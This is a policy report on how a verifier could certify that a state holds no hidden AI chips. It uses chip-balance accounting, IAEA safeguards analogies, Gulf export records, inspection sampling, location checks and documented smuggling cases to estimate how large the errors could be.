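# Certifying that a state has no hidden AI chips when it can make its own

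## What certifying the absence of hidden AI chips involves

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Developers of the largest models use thousands of them at once for months, and an H100, the chip from the American company Nvidia that is the standard unit of comparison, cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Most proposals for an international agreement limiting AI therefore try to control the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and moves AI chips into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100.

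Such an agreement needs a verifier, such as a rival state or an international body, to check that the parties comply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why a verifier would want to watch chips rather than software. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. About 90% of the most advanced chips also come from a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can put a camera and a power meter next to it. Undeclared compute, meaning accelerators that a state or company holds but has not reported, is harder to check. To certify that a state has none, the verifier has to rule it out across the entire country.

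### From wafer to server

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits on the wafer layer by layer over about three months. The process node, which is the generation of manufacturing technology and is labelled in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm), largely determines how much computing fits on a given area. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. AI dies are large, and the H100's measures a little over 800 square millimetres, so only about 60 fit on a wafer. Some of those will not work, and the share that does is called the yield. Outsiders mostly have to guess the yield, which strongly affects their estimate of how many chips a fab has made. A wafer with 60 dies gives 48 good ones at a yield of 80% but only 24 at 40%.

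A good die still needs memory beside it. Accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three HBM makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins one or more logic dies and several memory stacks into a single accelerator. Some packages fail, so packaging has its own yield. A company can also store finished dies for months or years before packaging them. Such a store, called a die bank, complicates chip counts because most of the work of making the accelerators is done before there are any accelerators to count. After packaging, a server maker mounts the accelerators on boards, often eight to a server, and the servers go into racks in a data centre.

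### Correct and complete declarations

The verifier's work begins with a declaration, an owner's confidential report of what it has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the American research institute RAND, proposes that organisations declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. A registry of individual chips would make ownership easier to check, but the scheme can work without one. Baker and colleagues consider ownership less sensitive than use, since a list of clusters reveals no model weights or algorithms. The list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union took the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the parties 120 days to make the inventory.

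Suppose a state declares 300,000 accelerators in twelve data centres, and inspectors visit all twelve and count 300,000. The declaration is correct, because every accelerator on it is where the state said it was. It would be just as correct if the state had left out a warehouse holding another 50,000 accelerators. Counting at the twelve declared sites therefore cannot establish that the declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

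The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, used to begin with a state's initial report and verify that it was correct. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, according to a timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy. Two years later it began a reform called Programme 93+2, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes as a way to verify that a state's reports are complete as well as correct. The reform led to a new model agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors additional legal authority. The agency still offers only "credible assurances" and says that absolute assurance is not possible. The IAEA has also written in its *Bulletin* that the completeness problem has no effective solution without a high level of cooperation from the state.

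The absence of AI chips may be harder to certify than the absence of nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium leave traces. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and the agency's laboratories can identify what a building once held from particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. An AI chip switched off in a crate leaves no comparable trace.

Baker and colleagues build the same distinction into their framework for AI. Their aim is to show that all large-scale use of AI compute, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, follows the agreed rules. They split the job into four checks:

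- **1.A:** the declared work took place as described.
- **1.B:** the declared work was within the rules.
- **2.A:** nobody ran undeclared work on declared clusters.
- **2.B:** there are no undeclared clusters, either inside known data centres or anywhere else. Chips scattered over many sites under one owner's control count as a cluster.

A state that wants to cheat will target whichever of the four checks is easiest to beat, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. It could also spread small violations over several checks, which Baker and colleagues admit complicates the rule. Very good meters in declared data centres therefore achieve little if the state can do its forbidden training elsewhere. Yet most of the design work has focused on declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more attention to chips already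 under control than to finding hidden chips or preventing new ones from escaping control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for recording all traffic in and out of a data centre, adopts the four checks but places 2.B wholly outside its scope.

How serious a failure at 2.B is depends on what the agreement forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about a few small secret sites, because a violator would still want the big monitored clusters for heavy training and might be detected there. This reasoning does not apply to running a finished model, which takes relatively few chips. The paper concludes that for rules on running models, monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers virtually every relevant cluster.

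### Searching for the buildings

A verifier can carry out 2.B by searching for buildings that house undeclared chips, or by tracking chips from the factory onward and checking whether any are missing. Whistleblowers and spies can help with both. Baker and colleagues rely mainly on tracking, in which inspectors check the owner and location of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. They list satellite images and visits to suspect sites as "supplementary", their term for methods that are too narrow or too easy to evade to complete any of the four checks.

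Searching works for large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, written for the research institute's public catalogue of AI data centres, lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as features that stand out from above. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, asked how small a site can be before these features become hard to detect.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has to remove that power as heat, which takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels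 and supermarkets. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady load of 10 MW day and night is unusual, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have one too. A 100 kW load is similar to those of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities above about 10 MW are mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below that.

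The 10 MW figure comes from one open-source study by Joshua Clymer (2025), whose automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four data centres are weak evidence for the exact detection limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest site a determined searcher could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better than anything in the open literature.

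All of this also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. A state that is trying could build underground, or inside what looks like another kind of plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state making such an effort might manage to hide a facility with somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, and they attach a large uncertainty to the whole range. Baker and colleagues point out that concealment takes more contractors and accomplices, any of whom might talk. But they also note that developers are having growing success with training spread over many smaller clusters, which makes a single large building, the kind satellites are good at finding, less necessary.

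The amount of compute that fits in a barely noticeable building is also growing, which makes the search harder. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page, updated in September 2026, that data centre in Nebraska hosts about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, and Epoch projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a building with 10 MW of equipment, which is barely big enough to notice, holds about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and would hold about 22,900 in 2028, nearly three times as many.

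Public data on the location of AI chips has large gaps even where nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue covers facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI targets only the largest sites, so a full search could find more. Still, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the institute as saying that some data centres will be too obscure to find, and that the many below 100 MW could add up to significant compute.

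Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. The ceiling is calculated by subtracting the chips whose owners are known from the number made, without any search for buildings, so it is only as accurate as the production total.

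### The chip balance

The subtraction has an exact form, with a long history in nuclear inspection. The IAEA takes the material a plant had at the beginning of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what inspectors find at the end. The difference is "material unaccounted for". A chip balance does the same for a whole state:

*H* = *S* + *P* + *I* − *E* − *R* − *V*

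All the terms are in H100-equivalents.

- *S*, the opening stock, is every accelerator in the state on the day the count begins, declared or not.
- *P*, production, is what the state's own plants finish after that day. Accelerators packaged from an old die bank belong here, even though the fab made the dies earlier.
- *I*, imports, is what arrives from abroad, by whatever route.
- *E*, exports, is what leaves.
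- *R*, retirements, is what the state has scrapped. Scher and colleagues would count a retired chip as a working one until its destruction is certified, which stops a state from moving chips off the books by calling them broken.
- *V*, verified holdings, is what inspectors have located and counted.
- *H*, the remainder, is what could be hidden.

With invented round numbers, a year's balance for a producing state might look like this:

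| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500,000 |
| Plus production (200,000) and imports (100,000) | +300,000 |
| Minus exports (20,000) and retirements (30,000) | −50,000 |
| Minus verified holdings | −740,000 |
| Remainder that could be hidden | 10,000 |

The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so it is very sensitive to errors in them. If the verifier knows the opening stock only to within 10%, the true stock could be anywhere from 450,000 to 550,000, and the remainder anywhere from −40,000 to 60,000. (A negative remainder is impossible, so getting one would mean that some entry is wrong.) If production is also uncertain by 20%, the upper end rises to 100,000, which is the top of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a concealed facility might escape a search.

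In nuclear accounting, the acceptable discrepancy depends on the type of material. It should be zero for separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and inspectors investigate any other result. For powders and liquids, the IAEA expects some discrepancy because every measurement has an error. Accelerators are separate items, most of them with serial numbers, so their discrepancy should also be zero. That is achievable only if someone counted each chip as it entered the total. If the verifier has to estimate the opening stock and production, it should expect some discrepancy, as with powders and liquids.

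A remainder of zero doesn't prove that there are no hidden chips either, if the entries come from the state itself. The methods of concealment in the IAEA's glossary include understating production or receipts and overstating shipments or discards. In the example above, the state could report production of 190,000 instead of 200,000, and its books would balance with 10,000 accelerators missing from them. Each entry therefore needs support from someone other than the state.

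Outside records can support nearly everything declared by an importing state, meaning one that makes no advanced AI chips. Its production is zero, and its opening stock is the sum of earlier deliveries minus any chips that have since left the country or been scrapped. The sellers have records of what they shipped, and a government that licenses the exports may hold a second record. The verifier can then match each shipment against the buyer's receipt, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. This matching will miss chips that reach the state through a middleman in a third country, but the foreign maker that first sold them has its own record of the sale.

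| Term | Who can confirm it for an importing state | Who can confirm it for a producing state |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock (*S*) | Foreign sellers, from past deliveries | Foreign sellers for the imported part; only the state for the chips it made |
| Production (*P*) | Zero, unless there is an undeclared fab | Only the state, from the records of its own plants |
| Imports (*I*) | Foreign sellers | Foreign sellers |
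| Exports (*E*) | Foreign buyers | Foreign buyers |
| Retirements (*R*) | Inspectors who witness the destruction | Inspectors who witness the destruction |
| Verified holdings (*V*) | Inspectors | Inspectors |

The two columns differ only in opening stock and production, but in the invented example those two entries account for 700,000 of the 800,000 accelerators on the plus side. Foreign firms that sell a producing state chipmaking machines or memory can help bound both numbers. The numbers themselves are in the records of the state's own fabs and packaging plants, and a state hiding chips would want to understate both.

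## Auditing a state that imports all its AI chips: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

An importing state's accelerators all come from abroad. A verifier that can trace deliveries back to the first one can therefore replace opening stock, production and imports in the chip balance with a single number, *D*, the total that foreign sellers have ever delivered:

*H* = *D* − *E* − *R* − *V*

The verifier lists the suppliers, collects their licence and shipment records, and compiles a list of serial numbers from them. It also needs records of exports and retirements since the first delivery. It then checks a random sample of the listed chips on site, and repeats the process as new chips arrive.

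The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are good test cases. Both are buying tens of thousands of accelerators, mostly from American firms that need US government permission to sell them. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* recounts that American officials have long worried that China could get access to American chips through the Gulf, so they have had reason to track the chips sold there.

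### The sellers and their records

Nvidia is the main supplier but not the only one. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a press release from the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, also names the American chip designers AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras as partners. Converge Digest's *Cisco, G42, and AMD to Build AI Infrastructure in the UAE* describes a planned G42 cluster of AMD accelerators. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, so either could ship chips to a Gulf subsidiary without a sale. The verifier needs all of these firms on its list.

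Few companies design AI chips, but many others sell them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, traces how Nvidia's chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers, which get the chips from a few large distributors. There are many small resellers around the world. Nvidia therefore knows how many chips it has sold, but not always which country they ended up in.

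Export licensing fills part of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to certain countries. According to Mondaq, it also requires one for any buyer with a parent company in China, even if the buyer is in the UAE. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a foreign company that resells a chip is liable too.

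Most of the paperwork goes from the exporter to BIS. The exporter applies for a licence, naming the end user and the quantity. Before the goods leave the United States, it files the shipment's details in the Automated Export System, a federal database. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings, but the public cannot. An auditor with access could match the licence to the filing, the filing to the airline's waybill, and the waybill to the receiving report at the buyer's warehouse.

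The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also attach conditions to a sale. For example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets terms for selling some chips to China, requires exporters to describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, list certain remote users, and have an independent American laboratory test chips from every shipment.

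For most buyers, however, the record ends at delivery. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's files show cumulative shipments rather than what is in a building today, and that its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. One group of pre-approved foreign operators, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year. Cumulative shipments are the right figure for the chip balance, because *D* is a cumulative total, but they are less useful to an inspector who wants to know what should be in a given building.

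### The Gulf deals

President Trump signed a series of AI agreements on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* cites American media reports that the UAE agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until 2027. The first project was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre by G42, OpenAI and others, with 200 MW due by 2026.

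The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, of "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". It is unclear from the wording whether this limit applied to each company or to both combined. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that each company was approved for 35,000.

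| Date | Buyer | Figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | Reported ceiling in the framework |
| By late 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | Chips in the country |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | Licensed additional shipments |
| November 2025 | G42 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Licensed purchases |
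| November 2025 | Humain | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Licensed purchases |
| October 2026 | Humain | 84 MW | Planned expansion |

Only one row describes chips that had arrived. Microsoft published that figure itself, and it covers a mix of Nvidia A100, H100 and H200 chips. The other rows give permissions or plans, and a company may use a licence slowly, partly or not at all.

The units also make it hard to count chips. Microsoft's licences are for 60,400 A100-equivalents, but the chips they cover are GB300s. If one GB300 does the work of about eight A100s, as it does in 16-bit arithmetic, the licences allow only about 7,500 physical chips, and a different measure of performance would give a different count. "GB300" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia uses the name for a module with two accelerators. 35,000 GB300s come to 87,500 H100-equivalents if each is a single accelerator, at about 2.5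 H100-equivalents, and to twice that if each is a module. An inspector can't match an "equivalent" to a serial number, so the verifier needs the number of physical chips of each model.

The Commerce Department made both November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its statement does not specify. According to G42's press release, the chips will be governed by its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that the company describes as approved under BIS guidelines. In February 2026, G42 also announced its "intent to develop and implement" an assurance framework for American chips (The National, 2026). Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes a system that would verify the location and physical control of the hardware and show regulators how G42 uses it. (Pax Silica is an American-led initiative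 on chip supply chains that the UAE joined in January 2026.) If G42 builds the system as described, a verifier would get much of the information it needs about G42's own chips, but would still be getting it from the company under inspection.

In July 2026 the American record of sales to the UAE became thinner. Under a BIS rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), several kinds of buyer in the UAE no longer need a licence for AI chips:

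- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep the exemption after that date, they must have become American companies or apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. BIS gives military and commercial reasons for the change, including the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. It expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods the rule covers. The rule does not cap the number of chips or require the exempt buyers to report their inventories.

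Exporters still have to report shipments that leave the United States, but a server built in Asia can go straight to Abu Dhabi. If the buyer is exempt, that server now needs no licence and appears in no American export filing, so the seller's books may be the only record of it outside the UAE.

The rule changes nothing for Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of Humain's latest expansion is for an unnamed American customer. At the same computing capacity per megawatt as Google's Omaha site, 84 MW would support about 70,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is a useful check on scale, but it can't replace a count of deliveries, which neither Humain nor G42 appears to have published.

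### Finding the chips

A verifier that has used the sellers' records to list every serial number delivered to the country should draw its inspection sample from that list. Inspectors can then ask to see a particular chip, and the owner has to produce it or explain where it went. If inspectors instead choose chips from the racks in front of them, every chip they choose will be present, and they will learn nothing about chips that are somewhere else.

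A random sample can be small if many chips are missing. Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *m* the number missing and *n* the number that inspectors ask to see. Each missing chip stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance of asking for at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ

If 350 of the 35,000 chips on the list are missing, inspectors who ask for 300 at random have a 95% chance of discovering it. If only 35 are missing, they need to ask for about 2,900 to have the same chance. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, and seven GB300s are enough to exceed that limit, at 17.5. To have a 95% chance of noticing seven missing chips, inspectors would have to ask for about 12,200, over a third of the total. Sampling alone can't enforce a limit that low, though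 it can show that nobody has removed enough chips for a large cluster.

The formula assumes that inspectors can recognise the right chip. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers linked to Super Micro had set out dummy servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine the labels for tampering and check that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch the chip on and verify its identity using the cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it. This takes longer, so they suggest reading serial numbers first and using the key for confirmation.

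Their study covers ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Six of them concern the location of chips. Leaving out a second type of video inspection, they are:

| Check | Rated effectiveness | What a pass establishes | How a cheat could beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Low | The papers agree on what the seller sent to whom | Forged papers, or resale after delivery |
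| On-site inspection | High | The sampled chips were in the building that day | Dummies and swapped labels |
| Remote video | Medium | The same, with less certainty and at lower cost | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random return request | High | The chip was close enough to reach an inspector by the deadline | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Delay-based location | High | A running chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Manipulated network traffic, or control of the server |

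The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement rather than test results. They assume an opponent such as a smuggler, a shell company or a state-linked buyer. A government hiding its own chips would be harder to catch, since it controls the customs service and can decide whether inspectors enter the country.

The least familiar of these checks is the random return request, in which BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that had gone to China would probably not arrive in time. The burden on the owner seems modest, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators, operators replaced about 0.45% of them each year. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake.

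BIS would need a registry of chips and their owners to choose serial numbers at random, and it doesn't have one. Avellar and Grunewald propose creating a registry that would ideally also cover chips resold from third countries, though they doubt that every foreign government would cooperate. The registry would be the most useful item in their study for a verifier, because every other check would rely on its list of chips. It would soon be out of date unless it recorded every new chip, change of owner and certified retirement.

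Inspections also require staff. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS would be short of money and reliant on outdated technology even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. They propose that accredited private auditors do much of the work, but the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

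Delay-based location verification limits where a chip can be without anyone visiting it. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with its built-in key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The nearest point of China is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, and light takes about 16 milliseconds to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in China, but it could be in Saudi Arabia or Iran.

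A delayed reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since a slow network can cause the same delay. A chip also has to be switched on and connected to reply, so the method doesn't work during shipping or storage. The owner of a hidden cluster could keep it off the internet. Inspectors would then have a reason to ask to see any registered chips that didn't reply, but they wouldn't be expecting replies from chips that were never registered.

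Avellar and Grunewald cite low cost estimates for the method: under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is building a version for its Blackwell chips that uses Nvidia's own servers.

Congress may soon make a check like this compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

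The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but it is now part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (3 December 2026) relayed a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House committee passed, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose a location check, but "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also qualify. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, which would give a cheat time to move chips. The objection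 is sound, though the department could fix this when it writes the rules.

The mechanism is meant to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", so it would not flag a chip kept in an undeclared building in the UAE. The requirement also takes effect when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would probably not cover most of the accelerators already installed in the Gulf.

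### What a verifier would still need

The whole American system has the same purpose as the bill, which is to find out whether chips are going to China or to other buyers that BIS has not approved. BIS does not need to know how many chips the UAE has in total, and has not tried to count them. Even its evidence about diversion has been weak. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) found that officials had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still concludes that export controls do not by themselves allow anyone to detect diversion through third countries.

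The public record therefore shows only how much the United States had agreed to let G42, Humain and Microsoft buy by late 2025. For the UAE since July 2026, it does not show even that, because the biggest buyers no longer have a limit on their purchases. A verifier with access to the confidential files could reach a much stronger finding but would still have to fill several gaps.

The verifier would need delivery lists by serial number from every designer and server builder, including for the years before any agreement. It would also need the resellers' records, since a chip sold to a company in Singapore may end up in Riyadh. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to trace every chip through that network, and would limit document checks mainly to direct sales by American companies. The verifier could instead start with the serial numbers of all chips the designers have ever sold and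 ask each importing state which of them it has, but this works only if most other states take part.

The agreement would also have to specify which state declares chips that are located in one country but owned or used by a company from another. Microsoft, an American company, has its own accelerators in Abu Dhabi, and Humain is building capacity in Saudi Arabia for an American customer. If one state declares the chips on its territory and another declares the chips its companies own, some chips could be declared twice and others not at all. Declaring by territory seems better here, because the state where the building stands is the one that grants inspectors the right to enter.

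The most serious gap in this audit is that nearly every outside record comes from the US government or from companies under its authority. That is acceptable if the United States is the verifier, or if the verifier trusts it. Under an agreement between the United States and China, however, China would have to consider that the United States and a friendly Gulf state might be hiding chips together. American companies could ship accelerators to their own subsidiaries in the UAE, leave them off the delivery list, and produce records that match. The July 2026 rule also shows that the US government can relax its record-keeping for reasons unrelated to verification.

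Other countries' records would help. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the dies and South Korean firms make much of the memory, so their sales limit how many accelerators American designers can have built. The records can't show how many accelerators went to Abu Dhabi, but they could show that the designers' worldwide totals were too low, which would make it risky to leave a large shipment off the list.

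### If the importer also buys from Huawei

So far the audit has assumed that all the sellers are American. Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's in China, wants to sell abroad too. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt and leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. The article mentions no buyer in the Gulf. Huawei also can't make enough chips for its customers in China, and recently raised the price of one model by 60%, so large exports may not come soon.

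Even modest exports of Huawei's Ascend chips to either state would weaken the certificate. The chips would not appear in BIS's files, and Nvidia's location servers would not cover them. The verifier would have to ask Huawei for its delivery records, and China's own chip total is uncertain. A verifier can compare Nvidia's sales with what TSMC made, but it would have to compare Huawei's records with those of another Chinese company.

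Chinese exports would also create an opportunity for collusion, because every chip sold abroad reduces the number that China has to account for at home. Suppose Huawei reports selling 20,000 accelerators to a friendly government but ships only 5,000, and the buyer confirms the full number. China could then hide the other 15,000 without leaving a gap in its accounts. Inspectors could discover this by asking the buyer to show them all 20,000 chips, but only if the agreement lets them into the buyer's data centres as well as China's.

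## How imported chips go missing, and how large the error is

An audit of a state's imported chips depends on the sellers' records. Smugglers have had a strong reason to falsify those records since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The number of chips they have smuggled is the best available evidence of how wrong such an audit could be.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

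The largest criminal case so far concerns an American server maker. The US Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The release does not name the company, but according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), it is widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the three had a firm in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and send many of them on to China without a licence.

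The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the firm bought, though news reports often treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. According to the release, at least $510 million worth reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, and it gives no other figure for China. The indictment says that most of the servers went to China but gives no total. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant (Fortune, 2026).

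The alleged scheme got past the paper checks because the buyer falsely said it would use the servers itself, and insiders at the seller helped prepare the false documents. A verifier matching shipments against receipts would have found that they agreed. The smugglers allegedly showed their dummy servers to the server maker's own auditors, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. In a similar case in Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use servers shipped to Malaysia, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

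Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, came under suspicion because it had imported more Nvidia chips than were counted at its sites. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that it imported about 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online's account of a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia catalogued equipment at the sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which leaves a shortfall of about 50,000, or more than a third of Megaspeed's imports.

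A shortfall does not prove smuggling, since some chips may have been in storage or in transit and the two figures may refer to different dates. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia said it found no evidence of diversion. American officials still suspect Megaspeed, and Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that a data centre operator removed the company from a site in Malaysia. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may lead back to China.

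If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips really were gone, inspectors who asked to see just ten chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have had a 99% chance of asking for at least one that was missing. BIS could not have drawn such a sample because it has no registry of chips. Both cases are therefore better evidence of what happens without a registry than of the limits of a well-run audit.

### Estimating the total

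Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely by renting them, which is generally legal.

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One uses evidence from indictments and investigative journalism about chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain. The other uses evidence of resale inside China, where reporters have counted sellers and asked how much they sell. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and enter the Chinese market, so the two methods should give roughly the same total.

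Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing capacity. Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that none did. Finally, it raises the total to account for undetected smuggling.

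The last step, dividing by the share of smuggling that has been detected, matters most, and the evidence for that share is thin. Epoch AI assumes it is about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80% (a note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%). Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, so Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually arrived. The true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

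Epoch AI combines its uncertain inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input at random from its range, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

Epoch AI estimates the number of resold chips mainly from the number of sellers and how many chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The range for sellers is based partly on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers smuggle in without a dealer.

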